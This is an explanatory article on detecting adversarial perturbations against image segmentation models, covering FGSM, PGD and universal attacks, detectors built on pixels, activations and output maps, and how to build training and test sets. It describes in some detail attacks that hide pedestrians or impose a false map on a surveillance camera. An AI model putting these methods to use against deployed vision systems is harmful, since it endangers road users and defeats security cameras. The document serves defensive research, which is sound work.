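# Detecting adversarial perturbations on image segmentation models with a separately trained detector

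## What is the detector asked to decide?

A semantic segmentation model is a neural network that assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. Such models are used in automated driving, video surveillance and robotics. An attacker can make many of the labels wrong by altering the image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. One safeguard leaves the segmentation model unchanged and adds a second classifier, the detector, which classifies each incoming image as clean or tampered with. Most early research on attacks and detectors concerned models that give a single label to a whole image, and segmentation came later and has been studied less.

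### Labelling a street

A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, car, person, building or sky, to every pixel of an image. Most of the experiments on attacks and detectors use street scenes from Cityscapes. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes the dataset, which was recorded from a moving car in 50 cities, mostly German ones. Annotators labelled 5,000 of the images in fine detail, spending more than an hour and a half on each. The benchmark scores 19 classes and divides the finely labelled images into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing.

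The model does not produce the labels directly. For each pixel $z$ of an image $x$ it outputs a probability $p(y \mid x)_z$ for every class $y$, and the label is the class with the highest probability:

$$\hat{y}_z = \arg\max_{y}\; p(y \mid x)_z .$$

A pixel on someone's coat might get a probability of 0.90 for pedestrian and 0.06 for rider, with the remaining 0.04 split among the other classes. At the full Cityscapes resolution of 1024 by 2048 pixels, that makes roughly 40 million probabilities per frame.

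The usual measure of quality is intersection over union. For one class, count the pixels that the model labels correctly (TP), the pixels it wrongly gives to the class (FP) and the pixels of the class that it misses (FN), over the whole test set. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}.$$

If 10,000 pixels show pedestrians and the model finds 9,000 of them but also labels 2,000 other pixels as pedestrian, the IoU is 9,000 / 12,000, or 75%. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over the classes. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) lists five modern models with mIoU between 77.0% and 82.3% on the Cityscapes validation images, so even a good model's map of a clean street is partly wrong.

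### Small changes that add up

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model's output wrong. "Small" usually means that no pixel value changes by more than a limit ε, the perturbation strength. Typical limits are between 2 and 16 on the common 0–255 pixel scale.

The simplest way to compute one is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for whole-image classifiers:

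$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ is the loss, which training minimizes. For a segmentation model, $L$ is the average of the losses at each pixel. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a tiny change raises the loss. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every value by ε in that direction.

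Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why so slight a change matters. If the model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, a perturbation that matches the sign of every weight shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. With ε fixed, this shift grows with the number of inputs, and a colour image of 512 by 1024 pixels has about 1.6 million. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out because its signs are unrelated to those of the weights. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, one network misclassified 89.4% of the images.

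Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and clips the result. In the form that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big),$$

where α is a step size smaller than ε and $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ pulls any value that has strayed too far back to within ε of the original. Because PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, it finds damaging perturbations that a single step misses. To steer the model towards a chosen wrong answer, the attacker puts that answer in place of $y$ and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for the false target.

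Both methods tailor the noise to one image, whereas a universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that works on many. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) computed such patterns by averaging the gradient over a set of training images at every step. The attacker then only has to add the pattern to each new frame.

Papers do not all define ε the same way. Metzen and colleagues define it as the largest change to any pixel value. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the root-mean-square change over the whole image. The two measures agree for FGSM, which changes every value by the same amount, but differ greatly for noise that turns a few pixels fully black or white.

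### What an attacker can do to a map

A segmentation model labels every pixel, whereas a whole-image classifier gives the image a single label, so an attacker can cause many more errors and choose among quite different kinds of damage.

The crudest attack corrupts the whole output map. In tests by Görnhardt and colleagues on the segmentation model SegFormer, PGD at its most damaging cut the mIoU to 2.7% of its clean value. Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021) noted in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models* that such attacks often damage the map so badly that anyone looking at it would spot the attack.

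An attacker can also make a model output a false map of the attacker's choice. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, made models output the shape of Hello Kitty, or a single flat colour, for ordinary street images. Metzen and colleagues chose a more plausible target, the label map of a different street, and used a universal perturbation to impose it. At ε = 10 out of 255, 91.0% of the pixels in unseen validation images took the label from the false map; at ε = 2, 60.9% did. An attacker could use this against a fixed surveillance camera, so that the model keeps outputting the map of an empty scene during a burglary. This control did not transfer to another network, PSPNet. The same perturbation cut PSPNet's IoU with the true labels from 75.8% to 8.8%, but its IoU with the attacker's map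 was only 9.5%.

The attack that matters most for a car deletes one class and leaves the rest intact. Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, had already found it easy to make a network replace the labels of entire regions with a convenient substitute. To hide pedestrians, Metzen and colleagues took the model's segmentation of the clean image, gave each pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel, and used the result as the target. They weighted the pedestrian pixels very heavily in the loss because there are few of them. Their universal perturbation at ε = 10 out of 255 hid 92% of the pedestrian pixels in validation images and preserved 86% of the others. Perturbations computed separately for each image did both almost perfectly.

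Mean IoU (mIoU) falls only slightly when an attack removes one class and leaves the others intact. If a model scores 80% on each of the 19 Cityscapes classes and an attack erases every pedestrian but changes nothing else, the pedestrian score falls to zero and the mean falls only to about 76%. That drop is smaller than the gap between the best and worst of the five models that Maag and colleagues compared. So although a low mIoU is good evidence that an attack did harm, a high one does not show that the pedestrians are still in the predicted segmentation.

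The altered part of the image also doesn't have to be the part that ends up mislabelled. Modern segmentation models label each pixel using image content far away from it, which makes them more accurate but also lets a perturbation affect distant pixels. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) perturbed only static background, such as road and buildings, to try to get moving objects, such as cars, labelled as the nearest background class. When the perturbation was kept at least 100 pixels away from any such object, in images of 512 by 1024 pixels, the attack still relabelled 65% of the targeted pixels for PSANet and 60% for PSPNet, two networks built to use wide context. It relabelled none for FCN, an older design that uses less context.

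They concluded that more accurate networks are more sensitive to such attacks. Their figures suggest that the cause is context rather than accuracy. DRN scored slightly below FCN on clean images, yet with a 50-pixel gap the attack relabelled 22% of the targeted pixels for DRN and 2% for FCN.

### The guard beside the model

The safeguard has few parts. Training of the segmentation model is over and its weights stay frozen. The detector computes a score $s(x)$ for each image, from the image itself or from what the segmentation model computes on it. The operator fixes a threshold τ in advance, and the system raises an alarm when

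$$s(x) > \tau .$$

Some papers reverse the scale. Maag and colleagues score each image by the probability that it is benign, so a *low* score flags it as adversarial.

The main alternative is to make the segmentation model itself hard to fool, usually through adversarial training, which generates attacked images during training and teaches the model to segment them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut their digit classifier's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained against PGD instead and argued that a classifier that withstands PGD will also withstand a wide range of other gradient-based attacks.

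Progress on segmentation has been less certain. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) attacked well-known robust segmentation models again with stronger and more varied methods, and found most of them far more sensitive than earlier reports had suggested. This is a reason to want a second line of defence, but also to read detector results with caution, because a detector can also look strong until it faces a stronger attack, especially from someone who knows it is there.

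A robust model still produces a usable segmentation of an attacked street image. A detector only raises an alarm and doesn't correct the labels, so the system needs another way to handle flagged images. However, a detector doesn't require retraining the segmentation model, and it leaves the model's output on clean images unchanged.

### Counting the errors

Suppose an evaluator runs the detector on 1,000 attacked images and 1,000 clean ones (the counts are invented):

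| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacked** | 900 true positives | 100 false negatives |
| **Clean** | 50 false positives | 950 true negatives |

The true-positive rate is the share of attacked images that the detector flags, here 900 / 1,000 = 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags, here 50 / 1,000 = 5%. Each rate is calculated from only one row, so neither depends on how common attacks are or gives the chance that a particular alarm is real.

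Lowering the threshold can raise the true-positive and false-positive rates but never lowers either. The ROC curve plots the first against the second for every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

Many papers also report a single point on the curve, such as FPR95, the false-positive rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of attacked images. If catching 950 of the 1,000 attacked images meant flagging 120 of the 1,000 clean ones, FPR95 would be 12%. Görnhardt et al. and Maag et al. instead report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 5%, which is 90% in the table.

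Performance at a single threshold matters because AUROC also gives weight to thresholds that no operator would choose. Görnhardt and colleagues also tested an object-detection model, which draws boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. Against an attack that makes objects vanish, their attack detector reached an AUROC of 70.6%, but at a false-positive rate of 5% it caught only 1.7% of the attacked images, compared with the 5% that flagging images at random would have caught.

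### Tampered, unfamiliar or wrong

An alarm could be the answer to any of three questions, and papers often let them run together:

- Was the image tampered with? That depends on the image's history, on whether someone changed it on purpose.
- Is the image off-distribution, that is, unlike those the model was trained on? Fog or a new camera can make it so without any attacker.
- Is the segmentation wrong? That depends on whether the map matches the street.

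Cordts and colleagues deliberately left heavy rain and snow out of Cityscapes, so a frame recorded in heavy snow is off-distribution for a model trained on that dataset, even if nobody has tampered with the camera or the image. Suppose the model still labels the road, the cars and the people correctly. An alarm on this frame is then a false positive for someone looking for attacks, but a correct result for someone who wants to know when the camera has left familiar conditions. If the model instead labels the snow-covered road as pavement, the segmentation is wrong and a warning would help the driver, but the alarm still counts as a false positive for attack detection.

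The results of Görnhardt and colleagues show that a detector can fail to identify noisy images yet behave correctly as a warning of bad segmentation maps. They set out to detect both attacks and ordinary disturbances, so they counted images with random Gaussian noise as cases to flag. At strengths of 1 and 2, the noise left SegFormer's segmentation largely unaffected, and their detector scored an AUROC of 51.4% and 54.7%, close to guessing. This was a failure to detect noise, but a detector meant to warn of bad maps should not flag these images. At strength 16, where the noise did real damage to the segmentation, the AUROC rose to 91.4%.

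The score depends on more than how badly an attack damages the segmentation map. The same detector's AUROC against PGD peaked at 99.9% at strength 4 and fell to 91.9% at strength 16, although the stronger attack damaged the map more.

Metzen and colleagues, and Nakka and Salzmann, measured the success of their attacks against the model's own output on the clean image, not against the annotators' labels. By that standard, a pedestrian whom the model missed before the attack does not count as an error. Nakka and Salzmann also built a pixel-level version of their detector and trained it to find the pixels whose predicted labels an attack had changed, rather than those whose colours it had changed. That comes closer to the third question than a verdict on the whole image does, but it covers only the mistakes that an attacker caused.

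## What can a second classifier see that gives an attack away?

A detector can look for traces of an adversarial perturbation in the image, in the segmentation model's activations (the values its inner layers compute), and in the map of class probabilities the model outputs.

What the detector reads determines how much access it needs to the segmentation model. A detector that reads the image can run without the model, although its developer usually needs the model to compute attacked images for training. A detector that reads activations needs access to a particular layer inside the model, and the operator will probably have to refit the detector whenever the model changes. A detector that reads the output needs only what the model returns, so it also works with a supplier's closed model.

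### In the pixels

The most direct approach is to train an ordinary image classifier to tell clean images from attacked ones. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) did this in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins* for models that give one label to a whole image. They used small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and everyday objects (CIFAR10). After training the model to be protected, they computed an attacked copy of every training image and trained a second network on both the clean and attacked images. On test images, the second network correctly classified at least 99% of the clean images and at least 99% of the attacked ones.

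On CIFAR10, Gong and colleagues trained the detector on FGSM images with ε = 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 8 out of 255. It flagged 99.97% of test images attacked at that strength and all of those attacked more strongly, but only 0.3% of those attacked at ε = 0.01. The detector had apparently learned to recognise FGSM noise above a certain strength, not attacks in general. It also failed on JSMA, an attack that alters selected pixels one at a time, until they added JSMA images to the training set. They reported that perturbing attacked images a second time to fool the detector did not get them past it.

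Frequency analysis helps explain why a classifier can pick up noise that people miss. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from low frequencies, which capture gradual changes in brightness across the frame, to high frequencies, which capture rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, because skies, walls and roads change gradually. FGSM noise often shifts the values of neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, so much of it falls in the high frequencies, where the image has little energy to mask it.

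*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that adversarial perturbations against a normally trained whole-image classifier were spread evenly over all frequencies, which gave them a larger share of high frequencies than natural images have. But removing high frequencies from the input did not by itself make a model robust. Excess high-frequency energy is a common sign of these attacks, but an attack can work without it.

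Perturbations against segmentation models can leave an even more regular trace. *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense* (2020) attacked 2,975 training images with a variant of FGSM and averaged the spectra of the perturbations. A grid of peaks appeared that was nearly identical in every attacked image and absent from the clean ones. The grid hardly depended on the type of image or the settings of the attack, but it changed with the architecture of the segmentation model. A likely cause is that the gradient passes back through layers that shrink and enlarge the image at fixed intervals, so the noise repeats at those intervals. This regularity makes the pattern easy to learn, but a detector that relied on it might miss perturbations computed on a different network.

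### In the activations

The method of training a small detector beside a frozen model goes back to work at Bosch that appeared shortly before the study by Gong and colleagues. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, also worked with whole-image classifiers. (Metzen was the first author of the paper on universal perturbations against segmentation models too. When recent result tables list a "Metzen attack", they mean that attack and have nothing to do with this detector.)

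They trained the classifier as usual, froze its weights and computed one attacked counterpart for every training image. This gave a balanced set, half clean and half attacked. The detector was a small convolutional network that branched off at one layer of the classifier, took that layer's activations as its input and returned a probability $p_{\mathrm{adv}}$ that the image was adversarial. Training minimized the cross-entropy

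$$J = -\,t \log p_{\mathrm{adv}} - (1-t)\log(1-p_{\mathrm{adv}}),$$

where $t$ is 1 for an attacked image and 0 for a clean one. An attacked image that gets a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that gets 0.1 adds 2.3.

The first classifier was a 32-layer residual network that labelled 91.3% of clean CIFAR10 test images correctly. Metzen and colleagues trained the detector on 45,000 images and their attacked copies. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, the limit ε was between 1 and 4 out of 255. They measured accuracy on clean and attacked test images together, so guessing would score 50%. The detector scored above 80% against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% against those that cut it below 10%. These scores count both missed attacks and false alarms as errors, so if the two are equally common, 90% accuracy means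 the detector flags one clean image in ten.

The best layer for attaching the detector depended on the attack. For FGSM and its iterative versions, a middle layer worked best. At that depth the network has already computed fairly abstract features but still keeps the full spatial resolution. A later layer was better for DeepFool, an attack that moves an image step by step just across the nearest class boundary. DeepFool makes a smaller change than the other attacks, so its effect may stay hard to detect until the layers near the output, though this explanation was not tested.

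Results were similar on larger images. On ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a detector attached to the classifier VGG16 after its fourth pooling layer reached 85% accuracy or more for every attack but one. The exception was an iterative attack that limits the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel value. At that attack's weakest setting, the detector did no better than chance. That setting allows an average change of about 1 out of 255 when spread over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, VGG16's usual input size. Yet a detector trained on the same attack at three times the strength recognised the weak version with 78% accuracy, so the activations did contain a trace of the weak attack that training on the weak version had failed to find.

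Metzen and colleagues explain the method's success geometrically. A classifier's boundary may run very close to the natural images and almost parallel to them, so a small step in certain directions crosses it. A detector then needs to learn only those few directions instead of every way in which an image can be unusual. This works if attacks choose their directions consistently, and the results suggest that the attacks in the experiments did. Metzen and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could exploit this dependence on consistency by adding randomness to make the perturbations less regular. They then trained a version of the detector against an attacker who adapts to it.

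Later measurements show how the trace grows inside a network. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, passed pairs of images through whole-image classifiers, each pair consisting of a clean image $x$ and an altered copy $x'$. With $z_k$ for the activations at layer $k$ and $D_k$ for how many there are, they computed the difference at each layer and its growth from one layer to the next:

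$$d_k = \frac{\lVert z_k(x') - z_k(x)\rVert^2}{D_k}, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}.$$

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) They first established a bound on how large $A_k$ gets under harmless changes to an image. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded that bound at one or more steps, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest jump accounted for about 70% of the total growth under attack. That fits Metzen and colleagues' finding that detection depends on the layer where the detector is attached, since a detector attached before the jump receives a much weaker signal.

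A detector on a running system can't compute these ratios, because it never receives the clean original. Yun and colleagues therefore trained small networks, on clean images only, to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer. They treated large or unevenly distributed reconstruction errors as a sign of an attack.

For segmentation there is a much cruder version. Qaseem, Kamal and Aman (2026), in *EGRNet*, built a small segmentation model for Cityscapes with a check on one inner layer. The check computes the overall magnitude of that layer's activations,

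$$A(x) = \lVert f(x) \rVert_2 ,$$

and flags the image if $A(x)$ lies more than two standard deviations from the mean for clean training images. This costs almost nothing to run and needs no attacked images to fit. If the magnitudes follow a bell curve, however, about 5% of clean frames will also fall outside the limits, and Qaseem and colleagues themselves mention false alarms as something to improve. The check also reduces nearly 1.6 million activations to one number. An attack that erases a single pedestrian could change a small patch of them completely and hardly move the total.

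### In the output map

A detector can check how confident the segmentation model is in its output. One measure is entropy, which is higher when a pixel's probability is spread over more classes. In the SegFormer tests by Görnhardt and colleagues, entropy detected FGSM with an AUROC of 95.7% but the universal attack with only 45.0%. A score below 50% means that the attacked images tended to have lower entropy than the clean ones. An attack that makes the model predict a specific false map can leave it more confident than it was on the clean image.

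A detector can compare different parts of a segmentation map, which it cannot do with a single label. Xiao, Deng and colleagues built a test on this in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*. Cropping an attacked image removes some of the surroundings that the model uses to label a pixel, including some of the noise that supported the false label. On a clean image, the labels mostly stay the same after cropping.

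They first segmented several random patches containing the same pixel and counted how often that pixel received each class label. With ten patches, the entropy of the labels is zero if all ten are road, and 0.69 if five are road and five are car. In clean images, the labels disagreed mainly along the edges of objects, where labelling is hard anyway.

The test itself compares regions:

1. Choose two random patches of 512 by 512 pixels, shifted against each other by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction.
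2. Run the segmentation model on each patch separately.
3. Compare the two label maps in the area where the patches overlap, and compute the mIoU between them.
4. Repeat this for K pairs of patches and average the results. An average below a threshold set on clean images raises the alarm.

This test needs only the predicted labels and doesn't require training a second network. Xiao and colleagues tried it on two segmentation models, DRN and DLA, with 500 attacked Cityscapes images per setting and two attacks designed for dense predictions, DAG and Houdini. AUROC ranged from 91% to 98% with a single pair of patches and was 100% in every setting with five or more pairs. Each patch is an eighth of a full Cityscapes frame, so running the model on five pairs takes a little more computation than segmenting the frame a second time. Running it on 50 pairs, the most they tried, takes as much as segmenting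 12 or 13 extra frames.

Those perfect scores come from attacks that replace the entire segmentation map with Hello Kitty or a flat colour. When the segmentations of two overlapping patches differ under such an attack, they differ over most of the overlap. An attack that deletes a few distant pedestrians changes a small fraction of the map's pixels, so the two segmentations could still match almost everywhere. The experiments did not include such an attack.

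Other tests alter the image instead of the crop. Xiao and colleagues also blurred each image and compared the segmentations before and after. This test reached an AUROC of at least 95%, but an attacker who knew about it could defeat it much more easily than the crop test. The comparison by Görnhardt and colleagues included a similar detector that ran the model on the original image and on simplified versions of it, tripling the computation. It reached 98.2% against PGD and 78.0% against the universal attack.

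Görnhardt and colleagues got a comparable signal from one pass by having the model predict a string of bits for each pixel, with a codeword for each class. Because the model predicts the bits separately, they can form a combination that matches no valid mixture of classes, and the detector uses the size of the mismatch. Their best version reached 75.9% against the universal attack. But the segmentation model has to be trained with these codewords from the start, so an operator can't add this method to a finished model.

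### Ships seen from above

Most studies test one kind of signal at a time. *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin* (Bouhlal and Brust, 2026) compared several on the same system. The segmentation model was a DeepLabV3+ that marks ships in satellite images, with a validation IoU of 0.90. It ran on a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer suited to drones and other unmanned vehicles.

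The study used ten sets of 10,000 altered images. Only two came from attacks that use the model's gradient: FGSM with ε = 0.02, and PGD with ε = 0.1 and five steps. If those values are on the usual 0-to-1 scale, they are about 5 and 26 out of 255, and the second is well above the range that most papers use. The other eight sets contained blur, random noise, salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels) or inverted colours, each at two strengths. The study counts these as black-box attacks (attacks made without knowledge of the model), but they are ordinary distortions, and an unfocused lens can produce blur without any attacker.

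Bouhlal and Brust recorded three groups of features for each image:

- **Image:** brightness and contrast, edges, texture, the Fourier spectrum, the error after JPEG compression, and basic file properties.
- **Model profiling:** the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the ship-probability map, together with the processing times of the model's operations.
- **Hardware:** memory use, processor load, temperature and power draw, sampled every 10 milliseconds.

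When the researchers processed one set of images after another, the device warmed up and its memory filled, so the hardware readings partly reflected how long it had been running. They switched to taking one image from each set in turn, which spread these effects evenly across the sets.

For every alteration and feature group, they then trained a separate classifier to distinguish the 10,000 altered images from 10,000 clean ones. They used 70% of the 20,000 images for training and the other 6,000, half of them clean, for testing. The results for the two gradient attacks were:

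| Attack | Features | Attacked, flagged | Attacked, missed | Clean, flagged | Clean, passed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Image | 2,994 | 6 | 14 | 2,986 | 1.000 |
| FGSM | Model profiling | 1,733 | 1,267 | 724 | 2,276 | 0.710 |
| FGSM | Hardware | 1,430 | 1,570 | 1,458 | 1,542 | 0.493 |
| PGD | Image | 3,000 | 0 | 7 | 2,993 | 1.000 |
| PGD | Model profiling | 2,817 | 183 | 750 | 2,250 | 0.889 |
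| PGD | Hardware | 1,422 | 1,578 | 1,447 | 1,553 | 0.489 |

For FGSM, the image features gave a true-positive rate of 99.8% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Model profiling gave rates of 57.8% and 24.1%. The hardware classifier flagged clean images slightly more often than attacked ones.

Detection from hardware measurements stayed at chance level for all ten alterations. Bouhlal and Brust suggest that the monitoring tool measured the whole computer, including background processes, and that any effect of the attack was too small to stand out. The attack may also have barely changed the measurements, since a network of this type performs nearly the same calculations whatever the pixels contain. Bouhlal and Brust cite mixed results from other hardware. One study of processor cache misses reached 99.25% accuracy, while another found no reliable pattern in processor counters.

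The profiling results depend more on the model's output than the name suggests. Where this group did well, the statistics of the probability map were the useful features, and the processing times contributed less. Three summary numbers capture very little of a map, so the modest scores are only weak evidence against output-based detection in general. Xiao and colleagues' test, which compares labels pixel by pixel, uses far more of the available information.

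Image features reached an AUROC of 1.000 on every alteration, and the most informative ones fit the frequency explanation. For FGSM, PGD and salt-and-pepper noise, these were the mean and spread of the Fourier spectrum and local binary patterns, a texture measure that records which of a pixel's eight neighbours are brighter or darker than it, but not by how much. On smooth water, a change of a few levels reverses many of these comparisons. In the usual numbering, the most informative bin counts pixels brighter than all their neighbours. Noise creates such isolated bright points and blur removes them. The JPEG error helped with FGSM for a related reason, because compression discards fine detail and an image with added noise therefore loses more. Inverting the colours left texture largely intact, but the average brightness of the colour channels revealed this alteration.

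Open water is a favourable background for detection because it has much less fine detail than a street full of leaves, gravel and brickwork. The study also tested each classifier only on the alteration it had been trained on, at the same strength. Bouhlal and Brust note that earlier Fourier-based detectors did well on FGSM and PGD but less well on DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which search for smaller changes. The ten alterations in the study included neither DeepFool nor Carlini–Wagner.

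The near-perfect scores on blur and inverted colours show that these classifiers respond to changed image statistics, even when nobody has attacked the model. File size was also one of the image features, so if the clean and altered images had been saved in different ways, a classifier could have relied on file size instead of the pixels. A random split can also put a clean photograph in the training set and its altered copy in the test set.

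## How are the training images and labels made?

A detector learns whatever separates the images labelled "attacked" from those labelled "clean". That may be the adversarial perturbation, but it may also be the file format or resizing method. If the test images are made the same way, the scores will look just as good in either case. How developers choose the images, compute the attacks and assign the labels mostly determines which of these the detector learns.

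### A procedure for Cityscapes

No standard procedure exists. A careful one for Cityscapes could run like this:

1. Freeze the segmentation model, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Divide the images by town. The 2,975 training images come from 18 towns and the 500 validation images from three others. Use 13 of the 18 towns to train the detector, two to choose between versions of it and three to set the threshold. Keep the 500 validation images for the final test.
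3. Bring every image to the size that the segmentation model expects, and store the pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255.
4. Compute attacked copies of each image with more than one attack and at several strengths, for example ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255.
5. Round the attacked copies to whole numbers, clip them to the range 0–255, and save them with the same code and in the same lossless format as the clean images.
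6. Label each clean image 0 and each attacked copy 1.
7. Train the detector on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.
8. Run the finished detector on the clean images from the three threshold towns. To accept false alarms on 5% of clean images, set τ at the score that 5% of these images exceed.
9. Run it once on the 500 validation images and their attacked copies, and report each attack and strength separately.

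The division into 18 and 3 towns is the one that Maag and colleagues describe. They shrank the images to 512 by 1024 pixels and attacked them at strengths of 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. Their iterative version of FGSM moves each pixel value by 1 per step, and the number of steps grows with the strength:

$$n = \min\{\varepsilon + 4,\; 1.25\,\varepsilon\},$$

which gives 5, 10 and 20 steps. A fixed number of steps would have made the comparison between strengths misleading, because an attack that takes five steps of size 1 can't use a limit of 16.

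The training images need perturbations of several strengths because a detector trained at one strength can miss weaker versions of the same attack. Gong and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 detector at a strength of about 8 out of 255, and it missed weaker versions of the attack it was trained on.

The threshold τ has to be set on separate clean images because the detector has been fitted to the training images and usually scores them lower than new clean images. A threshold set on the training images would therefore cause more false alarms than planned. Setting it on the test images makes the result look better than it is. Maag and colleagues report an average "optimal" detection accuracy of 89.36%, meaning the accuracy at the best threshold. An operator who has to fix τ in advance can at best match that figure.

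The number of test images also matters. With 10 clean and 10 attacked images, one mistake lowers accuracy by five percentage points, so a table of results will repeat the same few values. If the detector raises no false alarms on 10 clean images, its actual false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%, since $(1-0.26)^{10}$ is about 0.05. With no false alarms on 500 clean images, that limit drops to 0.6%.

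### Images the segmentation model already knows

Freezing the segmentation model keeps the attacked images effective against it. FGSM and PGD compute their noise from the gradient at the model's current weights, so the noise may no longer work well if those weights change. A detector that reads the model's activations would also have to learn from values that shift with the weights.

Some developers train the segmentation network and the detector together. *FSNet* (2021) describes a system that predicts where a segmentation model fails. Its developers trained the segmentation network alone for 20,000 iterations, then together with the failure detector for another 10,000. To check that joint training hadn't harmed the segmentation, they had to compare the network's accuracy with that of one trained separately, which is unnecessary when the segmentation model is frozen.

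But a frozen standard Cityscapes model was fitted to the same 2,975 images the detector trains on, so it makes fewer mistakes on them than on new streets and is probably more confident about them. If the detector reads the model's output map or activations, it learns what "clean" means from unusually tidy examples and may treat ordinary uncertainty about a new street as a sign of attack. A detector that reads only the pixels doesn't have this problem.

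The remedy is to train the detector on images that the segmentation model has never seen. According to *FSNet*, three earlier failure detectors (Direct-prediction, TCP and SynthCP) used a separate dataset of failures for training. For Cityscapes, the detector could be trained on the 20,000 additional images that Cordts and colleagues labelled only coarsely, provided the segmentation model was trained on the finely labelled images alone. Coarse labels are good enough because an attack can use the segmentation model's own prediction on the clean image in place of the correct answer $y$.

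### Which altered images count as attacks?

An attack on a segmentation model nearly always changes the labels of a few pixels, so developers have to decide how much damage makes it a success. One measure is the share of pixels whose predicted label changes:

$$D(x, x') = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_z(x') \neq \hat{y}_z(x)\big],$$

where $Z$ is the set of pixels, $x$ the clean image and $x'$ the attacked copy. For an attack that deletes pedestrians, the sum should run over the pedestrian pixels only, since a share of all pixels, like mIoU, would barely register the damage.

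In their whole-image experiments, Metzen and colleagues labelled the attacked copy of every training image 1, whether or not the attack had worked. A copy would get this label even if FGSM at ε = 2 changed only 1% of the predicted pixel labels, mostly along the edges of objects. This is the right label if the detector is meant to find tampering. However, the weakest copies barely differ from clean images and can make training harder, as they did at the weakest setting of one of the ImageNet attacks.

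Labelling failed attacks as clean is worse, because the training set would then contain FGSM noise labelled 0 at ε = 2 and the same kind of noise labelled 1 at ε = 4. This would teach the detector to ignore the pattern it is supposed to find. Leaving failed attacks out of the training set avoids both problems.

Attacked images whose segmentation maps stay almost intact should remain in the test set, with their results reported in a separate row. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 attacked images, 700 have badly damaged maps and 300 have maps that are almost intact. If the detector flags 680 of the damaged group and 60 of the others, its true-positive rate is 97% for harmful attacks and 74% for all attacks. A paper that gives only one of these numbers should say which.

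Görnhardt and colleagues counted Gaussian noise as something to flag, but a developer who wants an alarm only for attacks should label images with random noise, blur or fog as clean and include many of them in the training set. Without these examples, the detector isn't trained to distinguish an attack from any other departure from a sharp image of a dry street, and it may raise an alarm every time the weather changes.

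If every foggy training image is clean, the detector can learn that fog means "no attack" and miss attacks on foggy images. The developer should therefore attack some of the foggy images too, and do the same with blurred and noisy images, until the weather and the camera no longer help to predict the label.

### How many of each?

Four attacked copies of every clean image make a training set in which 80% of the images are attacked. A detector that always raised the alarm would be 80% accurate on it. More generally, a detector that minimizes cross-entropy moves towards the output

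$$p_{\mathrm{adv}} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)},$$

where π is the share of attacked images in the training set and $r$ is how many times more common the features of this image are among attacked images than among clean ones. If the features say nothing either way, $r$ is 1 and the output is simply π. At π = 0.8 the detector would therefore give a probability of 0.8 to an image about which it knows nothing, and at π = 0.5 it would give 0.5.

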